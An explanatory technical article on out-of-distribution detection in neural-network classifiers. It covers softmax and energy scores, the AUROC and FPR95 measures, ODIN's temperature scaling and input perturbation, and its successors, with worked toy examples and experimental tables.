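# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from gradients and from responses to small perturbations

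## Out-of-distribution detection: the task, the measures and the question of sensitivity

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a trained machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. The usual setting is image classification. A classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses can only answer with one of those three labels, even when shown a fox. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses medicine and driving to show why this matters. Without OOD detection, a diagnostic model will classify an unknown disease as a known one, and a self-driving car should hand control to a human when it encounters a scene it cannot recognise.

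Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, or familiar. Inputs from another distribution, usually one with classes that the network never learned, are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives a formal definition. A distribution is OOD if, for any share of its probability mass short of the whole, some region holds more than that share but practically none of the training distribution's mass. The definition covers inputs and labels jointly. For a dog classifier, a blurry photograph of a dog stays in-distribution because its label is still "dog", while a photograph of a fox is OOD even if it looks like a dog. Open-set recognition is a closely related task. According to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution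 Detection*, it typically holds back some classes of one dataset as the unknowns, whereas OOD work tends to use a second dataset.

A detector gives each input a score, higher for more familiar inputs, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without changing its weights.

### Why a classifier can be confident about a fox

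Take the classifier for cats, dogs and horses, with invented numbers. Its earlier layers turn a photograph into a feature vector z, here of three activations, and the length of z is the feature norm. The last layer turns z into one raw output per class, the logits f. Suppose each class puts a weight of 2 on "its own" feature and −1 on the other two. A cat photograph with z = (3, 1, 0) then has logits 5 for cat, −1 for dog and −4 for horse. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

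pₖ = exp(fₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, usually 1. The cat photograph gets a probability of 99.7% for cat, and this highest value is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Now suppose that a fox activates the same features at half strength, z = (1.5, 0.5, 0). The logits also halve, to 2.5, −0.5 and −2, but the classifier still assigns "cat" a probability of 94.3%. The probabilities must sum to one over the three known classes, so none is left for "something else". The exponential also turns modest gaps between logits into very unequal probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They also found that familiar inputs tend to get even higher top probabilities. The MSP is thus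 a bad measure of confidence on its own but a usable detection score, and it has served as the baseline since.

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities and can widen the gap. At T = 10 the cat photograph has an MSP of 51.1% and the fox 42.0%, a difference of 9 points where it was 5 before. Another way to recover the lost difference is the energy score,

S(x) = T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for the MSP (they define the energy as the negative of this quantity). With T = 1 the cat photograph scores 5.00 and the fox 2.56. Their real example is starker: a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The algebra is short. At T = 1 the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy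 score, so the MSP cancels the overall size of the logits, and the size is where the cat and the fox differ most.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score tracks the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary classifier training does not tie the score to a density. Adding the same number to every logit shifts the energy score by that number without changing the class probabilities or the training loss. The case for the score therefore has to rest on how well it separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs in real data.

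### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose one familiar input scores 1, four score 3 and fifteen score 6, while four unfamiliar inputs score 0.5, 2, 4 and 5. The familiar input has the higher score in 20 of the pairs with the first unfamiliar input, 19 with the second and 15 with each of the others. That is 69 of 80 pairs, an AUROC of 86%. A threshold of 3 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the unfamiliar inputs that score 4 and 5, so the FPR95 is 50% despite the fairly high AUROC.

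FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive", and papers differ on this. Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all four unfamiliar inputs means setting the threshold just above 5, which flags five of the twenty familiar inputs, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 25%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if the groups are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

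The two measures can also give conflicting results. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% with the MSP to 33.0% with the energy score, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. When the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got slightly worse.

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, as the fox does for the animal classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as a page of digits, clearly differ from it. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this effect in language too. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper text, told tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%, but reached only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. In image recognition,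 *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a new category looks so much like a known one that the network confuses the two with high confidence.

Researchers have not agreed on where near-OOD ends and far-OOD begins. Zhang and colleagues group the OOD datasets for CIFAR by image content. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 varied classes make similarity hard to judge, they group them by how well existing detectors perform. The near-OOD group for ImageNet is therefore defined partly by difficulty, and poor results on it are to some extent built into the grouping.

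### Sensitivity and its two gradients

The MSP and the energy score use only the network's output. Another family of detectors measures how the network reacts to a small change in its input or weights.

The input gradient is the derivative of an output or a loss with respect to the input, such as the pixels. The Jacobian collects these derivatives for all outputs. If we treat the three features of the animal classifier as its input and differentiate the logarithm of the "cat" probability, the gradient has length 0.011 for the cat photograph and 0.22 for the fox. A small change of the same size can therefore shift the log-probability about twenty times as much for the fox. The gradient is small for the cat because its "cat" probability is already close to 1 and can hardly increase.

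The parameter gradient is the derivative of a loss with respect to the weights, computed for one input. A new input has no label, so the detector has to supply the target for the loss. For the weight that links the first feature to "cat", the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss is (probability of cat − target) × (first feature). If the target is the predicted class, the size of this derivative is 0.008 for the cat photograph and 0.086 for the fox. If the target is one-third for every class, the sizes are 1.99 and 0.91, so the cat photograph has the larger derivative. A claim that unfamiliar inputs "have larger gradients" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity and the target.

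### Two opposite guesses

Much thinking about sensitivity starts from the data manifold, the thin region of input space near which natural data are assumed to lie. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a rough idea of how thin this region is for CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 numbers, but 98 directions account for 90% of the variance across the dataset and 216 account for 95%.

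On one guess, unfamiliar inputs should react strongly. Training fixes the network's behaviour only where there are data, and elsewhere the output may vary as steeply as chance left it. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, when the training data lie in a flat subspace and only the first layer learns. Each training step moves a first-layer weight vector by some combination of training inputs. All of these lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it never leaves its random starting value. At any point of the subspace the gradient in the perpendicular directions then has, with high probability, a length of at least

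√(kℓ / 2md)

where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace. With half the units active and nine-tenths of the dimensions outside, the bound is 0.47. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones, shrinks the effect.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If the loss is nearly constant along the manifold, it rises fastest at a right angle to the manifold. The gradient's direction relative to the manifold may depend on the stage of training. In the experiments of *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), gradients quickly aligned with the manifold early in training, then lost some of that alignment as the network fitted its labels more closely.

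Both arguments concern the slope at familiar points, in directions that lead away from the data, but a detector needs to compare the slope at familiar points with the slope at unfamiliar ones. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they measured the size of the softmax Jacobian along an ellipse in input space that passed through three training images. The size dropped sharply near each image and stayed level along random ellipses that came nowhere near the data. Confidence explains part of the drop, because the softmax Jacobian shrinks towards zero whenever one probability approaches 1. But they also counted how often the network crossed from one linear piece to another, which does not involve the softmax, and this count also fell near training data.

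Their networks were all fully connected, so the result may not carry over to other designs. Some individual test images were also an exception, because they were misclassified yet had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. A network can therefore be very insensitive to small changes in an input that it classifies confidently but wrongly, and detectors are meant to catch confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

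The rival hypothesis is that a network responds weakly to unfamiliar inputs because it has learned strong responses only to features it saw in training. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that detectors built on logits work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the known classes averaged about ten such features, and images of the four held-out classes averaged about six.

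In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it, and then examined 857 images of new classes. For the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise its class's logit accounted for 6.2 points of the drop. Features that the object normally suppresses accounted for another 1.1 points, and the rest for less than 0.2. The images with the highest top logits contained new objects that activated the familiar features more than the average known object did, and the top logit failed to detect these objects as new.

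Weak sensitivity is a natural inference from weak activation. An inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back, and the derivative worked out above for a last-layer weight is proportional to the feature that the weight multiplies, so smaller features reduce it. However, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks do pick up information about novelty, which small weights learned in training then weaken. It reports better detection from using the features both before and after this weakening. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network never encoded.

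Dietterich and Guyer also report a result that does not fit easily with a simple reading of their own hypothesis. ODIN, an early and influential detector, slightly changes each image to raise its top probability, on the premise that the probability rises more for familiar images. They did not observe this in their experiments. Some current detectors assume that familiar inputs are more sensitive to such changes, and others assume that unfamiliar inputs are. A detector that makes the wrong assumption for its network would rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar.

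| Detector family | What it differentiates or perturbs | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-raising nudges (ODIN) | The input, moved to raise the top probability | Familiar inputs gain more |
| Confidence-lowering nudges | The input, moved to lower the top probability | Unfamiliar inputs lose more |
| Parameter-gradient size | A loss, with respect to the weights | Either, depending on the loss and its target |
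| Parameter-gradient direction | The same gradient, set against those of training data | Unfamiliar inputs point in unusual directions |
| Fisher information and curvature | The log-likelihood, with respect to the weights | Unfamiliar inputs react more |
| Generative and diffusion models | The model's likelihood or denoising output | Unfamiliar inputs give atypical values |
| Adversarial-input detectors | The input, with noise added or fine detail removed | Adversarial inputs react more |

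## ODIN: raising a classifier's confidence with a small change to the input

ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), is a post-hoc detector that changes the MSP computation in two ways. It divides the logits by a very large temperature, and before computing the score, it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident in its own prediction.

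### The algorithm

ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, the step size ε and the threshold δ. For each image x it works as follows.

1. Run the network on x to get the logits f, and note the predicted class ŷ, which has the largest logit.
2. Compute S(x; T), the softmax probability of that class at temperature T.
3. Backpropagate from log S(x; T) to the pixels. The result is the input gradient ∇ₓ log S(x; T).
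4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
5. Run the network on x̃ and compute its maximum softmax probability at the same T. Accept x as familiar if the result is above δ, and reject it otherwise.

The sign function returns +1 or −1 (or 0 for a zero gradient), so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount, ε, regardless of the gradient's size. For one of the networks in the original experiment, the best ε was usually 0.0014, which is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

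Step 4 reverses the fast gradient sign method, an attack that uses the same kind of step to lower the probability of an image's true class. ODIN raises the probability of whichever class the network predicts, so it needs no label. It uses the shifted image only for detection. The classifier still labels the original image, so its accuracy on familiar images stays the same.

ODIN requires two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while the MSP requires a single forward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, ODIN triples the computation. It also requires access to the network's weights, so a user who can see only the outputs of a remote model cannot run it.

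### Why a large temperature helps, and then stops helping

In an invented example, a classifier with ten classes receives two images. The first is a photograph of a dog. The "cat" logit is 2 below the "dog" logit and the other eight are each 11 below, so the mean gap is 10. The second image is unfamiliar, and its other nine logits are each 5 below the largest, so the mean gap is 5.

At T = 1 the dog has an MSP of 0.881 and the unfamiliar image 0.943, which is the wrong order. The dog's score is lower because its logit for "cat" is close to its logit for "dog". Since exp(−2) is thousands of times larger than exp(−11), "cat" takes nearly all the remaining probability. At T = 10 the order is right, with 0.223 for the dog and 0.155 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1000 the scores are 0.1009 and 0.1005, both barely above 0.1, the value when all ten classes are equally likely. These scores mean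 nothing as probabilities, but only their ranking matters, and a threshold of 0.1007 would separate the two images.

Liang and colleagues explain this with a Taylor expansion. Let N be the number of classes, U₁ the mean gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U₂ the mean of the squared gaps. When T is large compared with the gaps,

S ≈ 1 / (N − ((N − 1)/T) · (U₁ − U₂/2T))

The score therefore rises with U₁ and falls with U₂. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that familiar images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with a similar U₁, familiar ones tend to have a larger U₂, which makes them harder to detect. U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, and the gaps vary more for familiar images because some known classes resemble each other. They compare a dog photograph, whose "dog" logit is close to "cat" and far from "car" and "truck",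 with an unfamiliar image that has one large logit and the rest close together.

A large T makes the harmful term, U₂/2T, negligible. The dog in the example has a U₂ of 108, so the term is 5.4 at T = 10, more than half the size of U₁, but only 0.054 at T = 1000. From there on, U₁ alone determines the ranking, and raising T further has almost no effect. Liang et al. also prove that without the pixel step the detection error converges to a constant as T grows, because T · (N − 1/S) converges to (N − 1)U₁. For the two images the limits are 90 and 45, and at T = 1000 the values are already 89.5 and 44.9. In their experiments, the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

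The expansion is a poor approximation at T = 1, where the softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. It therefore explains the behaviour at high temperatures better than it explains why the ordinary MSP fails. The claims about U₁ and U₂ describe observed tendencies, which could differ in another network.

A little algebra gives a simpler reading of the limit. U₁ is N/(N − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the average logit. At a very high temperature, and without the pixel step, ODIN thus ranks images by how far the winning logit stands above the average. Adding the same number to every logit leaves this ranking alone, whereas it shifts the energy score. The temperature also changes what the pixel step does. The gradient in step 3 is

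∇ₓ log S = (1/T) · (∇ₓ f_ŷ − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓ fᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature T. At T = 1000 all the pᵢ are close to 1/N, so the step widens the gap between the winning logit and the average, the same quantity that the score measures. At T = 1 it mostly pushes the winner away from its nearest rivals.

### The 2017 experiment

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10), on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. They took unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, and from LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scenes. The CIFAR networks accept only images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers either cut a random patch of that size from each picture or shrank the whole picture. They also used two sets of pure noise as unfamiliar inputs.

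ODIN's temperature and step size were chosen separately for each unfamiliar dataset, by searching ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004 for the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images. The detector was tuned on images from the same datasets it was tested on, which makes the results look better than they should. The table shows the FPR95 of the MSP and then of ODIN, in per cent.

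| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
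| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |

ODIN beat the baseline in every case, and by a wide margin by 2017 standards, but the gain depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10 the Wide ResNet had a lower test error than the DenseNet (3.7% against 4.8%), yet with it ODIN mistook about five times as many cropped TinyImageNet images for in-distribution inputs. AUROC also improved much less than FPR95 on the Wide ResNet, rising only from 92.9% to 94.2% for cropped TinyImageNet. Much of the improvement was therefore near the chosen operating point.

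ODIN's error rate also depended on the type of unfamiliar image. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ODIN accepted about 17% of the cropped images and 44% to 50% of the shrunk ones. Liang and colleagues measured how much each dataset differed from CIFAR-100 using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples. The distances were 0.41 and 0.43 for the cropped sets and between 0.09 and 0.12 for the shrunk sets. A shrunk image still shows a whole scene or object, as CIFAR images do, while a cropped image often shows only a piece of texture. All of these are far-OOD tests, and ODIN helped much less when the unfamiliar images came from classes similar to the known ones.

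They also compared the classifier's accuracy on the familiar images that ODIN accepted and rejected. With a threshold that accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet classified about 98.5% of the accepted images correctly and only about 82% of the rejected ones. Many of ODIN's false alarms are therefore images that the classifier was more likely to get wrong.

### How much comes from the temperature and how much from the pixel step

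The headline figures combine the effects of temperature scaling and the input perturbation, but the tuning results make it possible to separate them. For cropped LSUN, the search selected T = 1000 and ε = 0 on both CIFAR-10 networks, so ODIN's whole gain on that dataset came from the temperature.

Liang and colleagues also applied the settings tuned on one dataset to all the others. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN probably show the effect of temperature alone, and those tuned on cropped TinyImageNet the effect of temperature and pixel step together. This assumes that the second round of tuning picked the same values as the first, which is likely but not certain: for the DenseNet on cropped LSUN the two rounds give slightly different figures, 8.7% and 8.1%. The FPR95 values for the CIFAR-10 networks are:

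| Network and unfamiliar images | MSP | T = 1000 only | T = 1000 and pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet, LSUN cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| WRN-28-10, TinyImageNet cropped | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| WRN-28-10, TinyImageNet shrunk | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| WRN-28-10, LSUN cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 28.1% |

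On this reading, the temperature accounts for 28 of the 30 points in ODIN's best-known result, a drop in the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. The pixel step helps more on the shrunk images, where it halves the DenseNet's remaining errors, but it makes detection worse on cropped LSUN for both networks.

With both kinds of noise images, however, the search gave T = 1 for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, so the pixel step was the only change to the MSP. FPR95 fell from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise and from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise. The pixel step can therefore greatly improve detection by itself, at least for images that look nothing like photographs.

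### Generalized ODIN: dropping the unfamiliar tuning data

ODIN's two settings are tuned on a sample of unfamiliar inputs, but in practice nobody has a sample of the ones that will turn up later. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) replaces both settings with ones that need only familiar data.

Their substitute for the temperature is a number that the network learns to compute for each image. They split every logit into a quotient,

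fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

where g(x) is a value between 0 and 1 that an extra layer computes from the feature vector, and hᵢ(x) measures how well the features match class i. In the version they found most robust, hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned vector for the class. The network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. For detection, they discard the quotient and use the largest hᵢ(x), or g(x) itself, as the score.

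The idea comes from the rule for conditional probability. A classifier outputs the probability of a class given that the image is familiar. This equals the probability that the image is familiar and belongs to the class, divided by the probability that it is familiar. If these are 0.09 and 0.1 for an unfamiliar image, the classifier outputs 0.9 and looks confident although both numbers are low. Hsu and colleagues hope that h will behave like the numerator and g like the denominator. They acknowledge that nothing forces this to happen, because training includes no unfamiliar images.

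Their own results support h better than g. In a 34-layer ResNet (another convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine version of h distinguished familiar images from cropped TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 92.6%, without changing the input. The matching g reached 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Strong dropout, which switches off a random share of the features during training, raised g to 81.6% but lowered h to 88.3%.

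To choose ε, they take a set of familiar images and pick the step size that raises their total score the most, out of six values from 0.0025 to 0.08. If the coarse grid overshoots, they suggest halving the chosen value. The method relies on ODIN's premise that the perturbation raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, but it never tests this on unfamiliar images. The grid also leaves out zero, the value Liang and colleagues selected for detecting cropped LSUN images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

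The evidence for this way of choosing ε is mixed. Hsu and colleagues tested ordinary ODIN using DenseNets and cropped TinyImageNet, with T fixed at 1000 and ε chosen on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 44.0%, against 74.7% for the MSP. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than the MSP, at 52.2% against 50.0%, and the result varied widely between training runs. Either the fixed T or the choice of ε could explain the poor CIFAR-10 result. The full method, with the cosine h and the pixel step, had a much lower FPR95 of 12.2% on CIFAR-100 and 6.6% on CIFAR-10.

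Most of that improvement seems to come from the new output layer. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC for cropped TinyImageNet was 78.9% with the MSP, 92.6% with the cosine h, and 95.3% with the cosine h and the pixel step. The new layer has to be present during training, so Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc detector. It also lowered the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%, though with dropout the drop was only about one point.

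### The same pixel step with other scores

Nothing in step 4 requires a softmax. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to a score based on distances between feature vectors. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of an image with feature vector z is

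M(x) = max over classes c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It counts a deviation as large when familiar images of the same class rarely deviate in that direction. The pixel step becomes

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

and moves the image so that its features come closer to the nearest class mean. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) writes the rule exactly as Liang and colleagues write theirs, with M in place of log S. Lee and colleagues searched much larger steps, up to 0.2, which is fifty times the largest value in the original ODIN search.

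They measured the step's effect using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Using only the last layer's features, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.5% without the step and 7.7% with it. For comparison, FPR95 was 67.5% for the MSP and 13.5% for ODIN. Combining Mahalanobis scores from several layers gave 8.6% without the step and 3.6% with it. The step therefore lowered FPR95 by 38 points for the single-layer score and 5 points for the combined one. The combined detector also needs more computation, because it computes a separate gradient and shifted image for each layer. Like the original ODIN, it used some of the unfamiliar images for tuning.

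Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, looked for unusual patterns of activation inside a skin-lesion classifier instead of a low output probability. ODIN's settings are normally tuned to improve detection, but they chose T = 2 and ε = 0.2 because these values made the MSP useless, with an AUROC of 50%. This large perturbation made the first convolutional layer much better at detecting photographs taken with ordinary cameras and phones, which differ from the close-up images in the training set. The layer's AUROC rose from 41.6% to 85.4%, and all eight layers together reached 91.0%, against 74.5% for ordinary ODIN. On dermatofibroma, a skin condition left out of training, the same procedure scored 47.6%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary ODIN and 80.9% for the plain MSP.

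## Why familiar inputs respond more strongly to confidence-raising changes

ODIN's pixel step helps only if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues explain why it might with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log-score near an image as a straight line. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓ log S(x; T). A small change δ to the image changes the log-score by about g · δ, the sum over all pixel values of slope times change. ODIN uses δ = ε · sign(g), so every term in the sum is ε times the absolute value of a slope, and no two terms cancel:

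log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖g‖₁

‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. For an image with only two pixel values and slopes of 3 and −2, a step of ε = 0.01 raises the first value and lowers the second. To first order, this gains 0.05, the most that any change can gain if it moves each value by at most ε.

In the expansion, ODIN's log-score is approximately the unshifted log-score plus ε times a gradient norm, so if two images start with the same score, the one with the larger norm ends up with the higher score. The pixel step therefore helps if familiar images have larger norms, which depends partly on the temperature. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which introduced the detector GradNorm, points out that ODIN uses gradients only implicitly, since its score still comes from the output for the shifted image.

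### The gradient at low and high temperature

Differentiating log S = f_ŷ/T − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T) gives the formula from the previous section: the gradient of the winning logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, divided by T. The probabilities sum to one, so the terms can be grouped by rival class:

g = (1/T) · Σ_{i≠ŷ} pᵢ · ∇(f_ŷ − fᵢ)

Each rival contributes the slope of the winner's lead over it, weighted by the rival's probability.

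At T = 1 the rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − p_ŷ, which is close to zero for a confident prediction. The gradient therefore vanishes as the confidence approaches 1, however steep the leads are. In the animal classifier from the first section, with its three features as the input, the slopes of the leads have an L1 norm of 6 for both the cat and the fox. The rivals' combined probability is 0.0026 for the cat and 0.057 for the fox, so the gradient norms are 0.016 and 0.34. A step of 0.1 raises the cat's probability from 99.7% to 99.9% and the fox's from 94.3% to 96.8%, which brings the two scores closer together. If a familiar image has a confidence of 99.9% and an unfamiliar one 90%, the familiar image's leads must be a hundred times as steep for its log-confidence to rise by the same amount.

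At a very high temperature every pᵢ is close to 1/N and this damping disappears. Let G be the amount by which the winning logit exceeds the average logit:

G(x) = f_ŷ(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The log-score is then approximately −log N + G/T, and its gradient is ∇G/T. Dividing by T does not change the order of the images, so ODIN effectively ranks them by

G(x) + ε ‖∇G(x)‖₁

G is 5 for the cat and 2.5 for the fox. The toy classifier is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and the norm of ∇G is 4 for both images. A step of 0.1 raises both values of G by 0.4 and leaves their difference at 2.5. The pixel step therefore doesn't help separate two images at high temperature when a linear classifier assigns them to the same class. Any benefit has to come from nonlinear layers, which give different images different slopes.

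### How the logit gap constrains the gradient norm

For one kind of network, G and its gradient are tied together exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that each output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals its input gradient multiplied by the input:

f(x) = ∇ₓf(x) · x

The reason is that such a network scales with its input. If we double every pixel value, the same units stay active and every activation doubles, so the output doubles too. G is a difference of logits, so it obeys the same rule while the predicted class stays the same. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the product of ∇G and x can never exceed the sum of the absolute slopes, and therefore

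‖∇G(x)‖₁ ≥ G(x)

For example, suppose a network takes two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₂ − x₁), with G = 2h₁ + h₂.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Active units | G | Gradient of G | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0.6) | both | 5.6 | (5, 1) | 6 |
| B: (0.2, 1) | h₂ only | 2.8 | (−1, 3) | 4 |
| C: (0.4, 1) | both | 3.0 | (5, 1) | 6 |

In each row, multiplying the gradient by the image gives the gap G; for A, 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 5.6. A large gap forces a large norm, so image A must have a norm of at least 5.6. Image B has a smaller gap and a smaller norm because one of its units is off and passes no gradient back. Image C has nearly as small a gap as B but the same norm as A, so a small gap does not guarantee a small norm.

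This suggests that the pixel step partly measures the size of the logit gap. The temperature-scaled score already contains the gap, so measuring it again cannot improve detection. If the norm were always, say, 200 times the gap, a step of ε = 0.0014 would multiply every G by 1.28 and leave the ranking unchanged. The step can change the ranking only if the ratio of the norm to the gap varies between inputs.

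The inequality's guaranteed minimum gain is also very low, only 0.013 for an image with G = 9 at ε = 0.0014. Real gains can be far larger because the positive and negative terms in ∇G · x mostly cancel across an image's thousands of pixel values, whereas the L1 norm sums absolute values. If the average absolute slope over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image is 0.5, the same step adds about 2.2.

The identity is exact only without biases, and most classifiers have them. In general, Srinivas and Fleuret show, the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input plus a second term that collects the contribution of every bias:

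f(x) = ∇ₓf(x) · x + ∇_b f(x) · b

The biases include the stored averages of batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks. In the simplest case, increasing the bias on a class's output can raise its logit by any amount without changing the input gradient. The DenseNets and Wide ResNets in Liang and colleagues' experiments use batch normalisation, so for these networks the link between gap and norm is at best a tendency.

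How strong the tendency is also depends on training. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, penalizing large input gradients to varying degrees. The networks that were harder to fool with small changes also had a higher median alignment between an image and its gradient. In a network without biases, the gap between two class scores equals the length of the gap's gradient, times the length of the image, times the cosine of the angle between them. A network trained in this way can therefore produce a given gap with a smaller gradient, so a relationship between gap and gradient norm measured in an ordinary classifier may not hold in a robust one.

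### What the measurements show

Liang and colleagues measured ‖g‖₁ in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with T = 1000, and found that CIFAR-10 test images tended to have larger values than images from most of the unfamiliar datasets. Familiar images also tended to have larger gradient norms than unfamiliar images with the same softmax scores, so their larger logit gaps alone don't seem to explain the difference.

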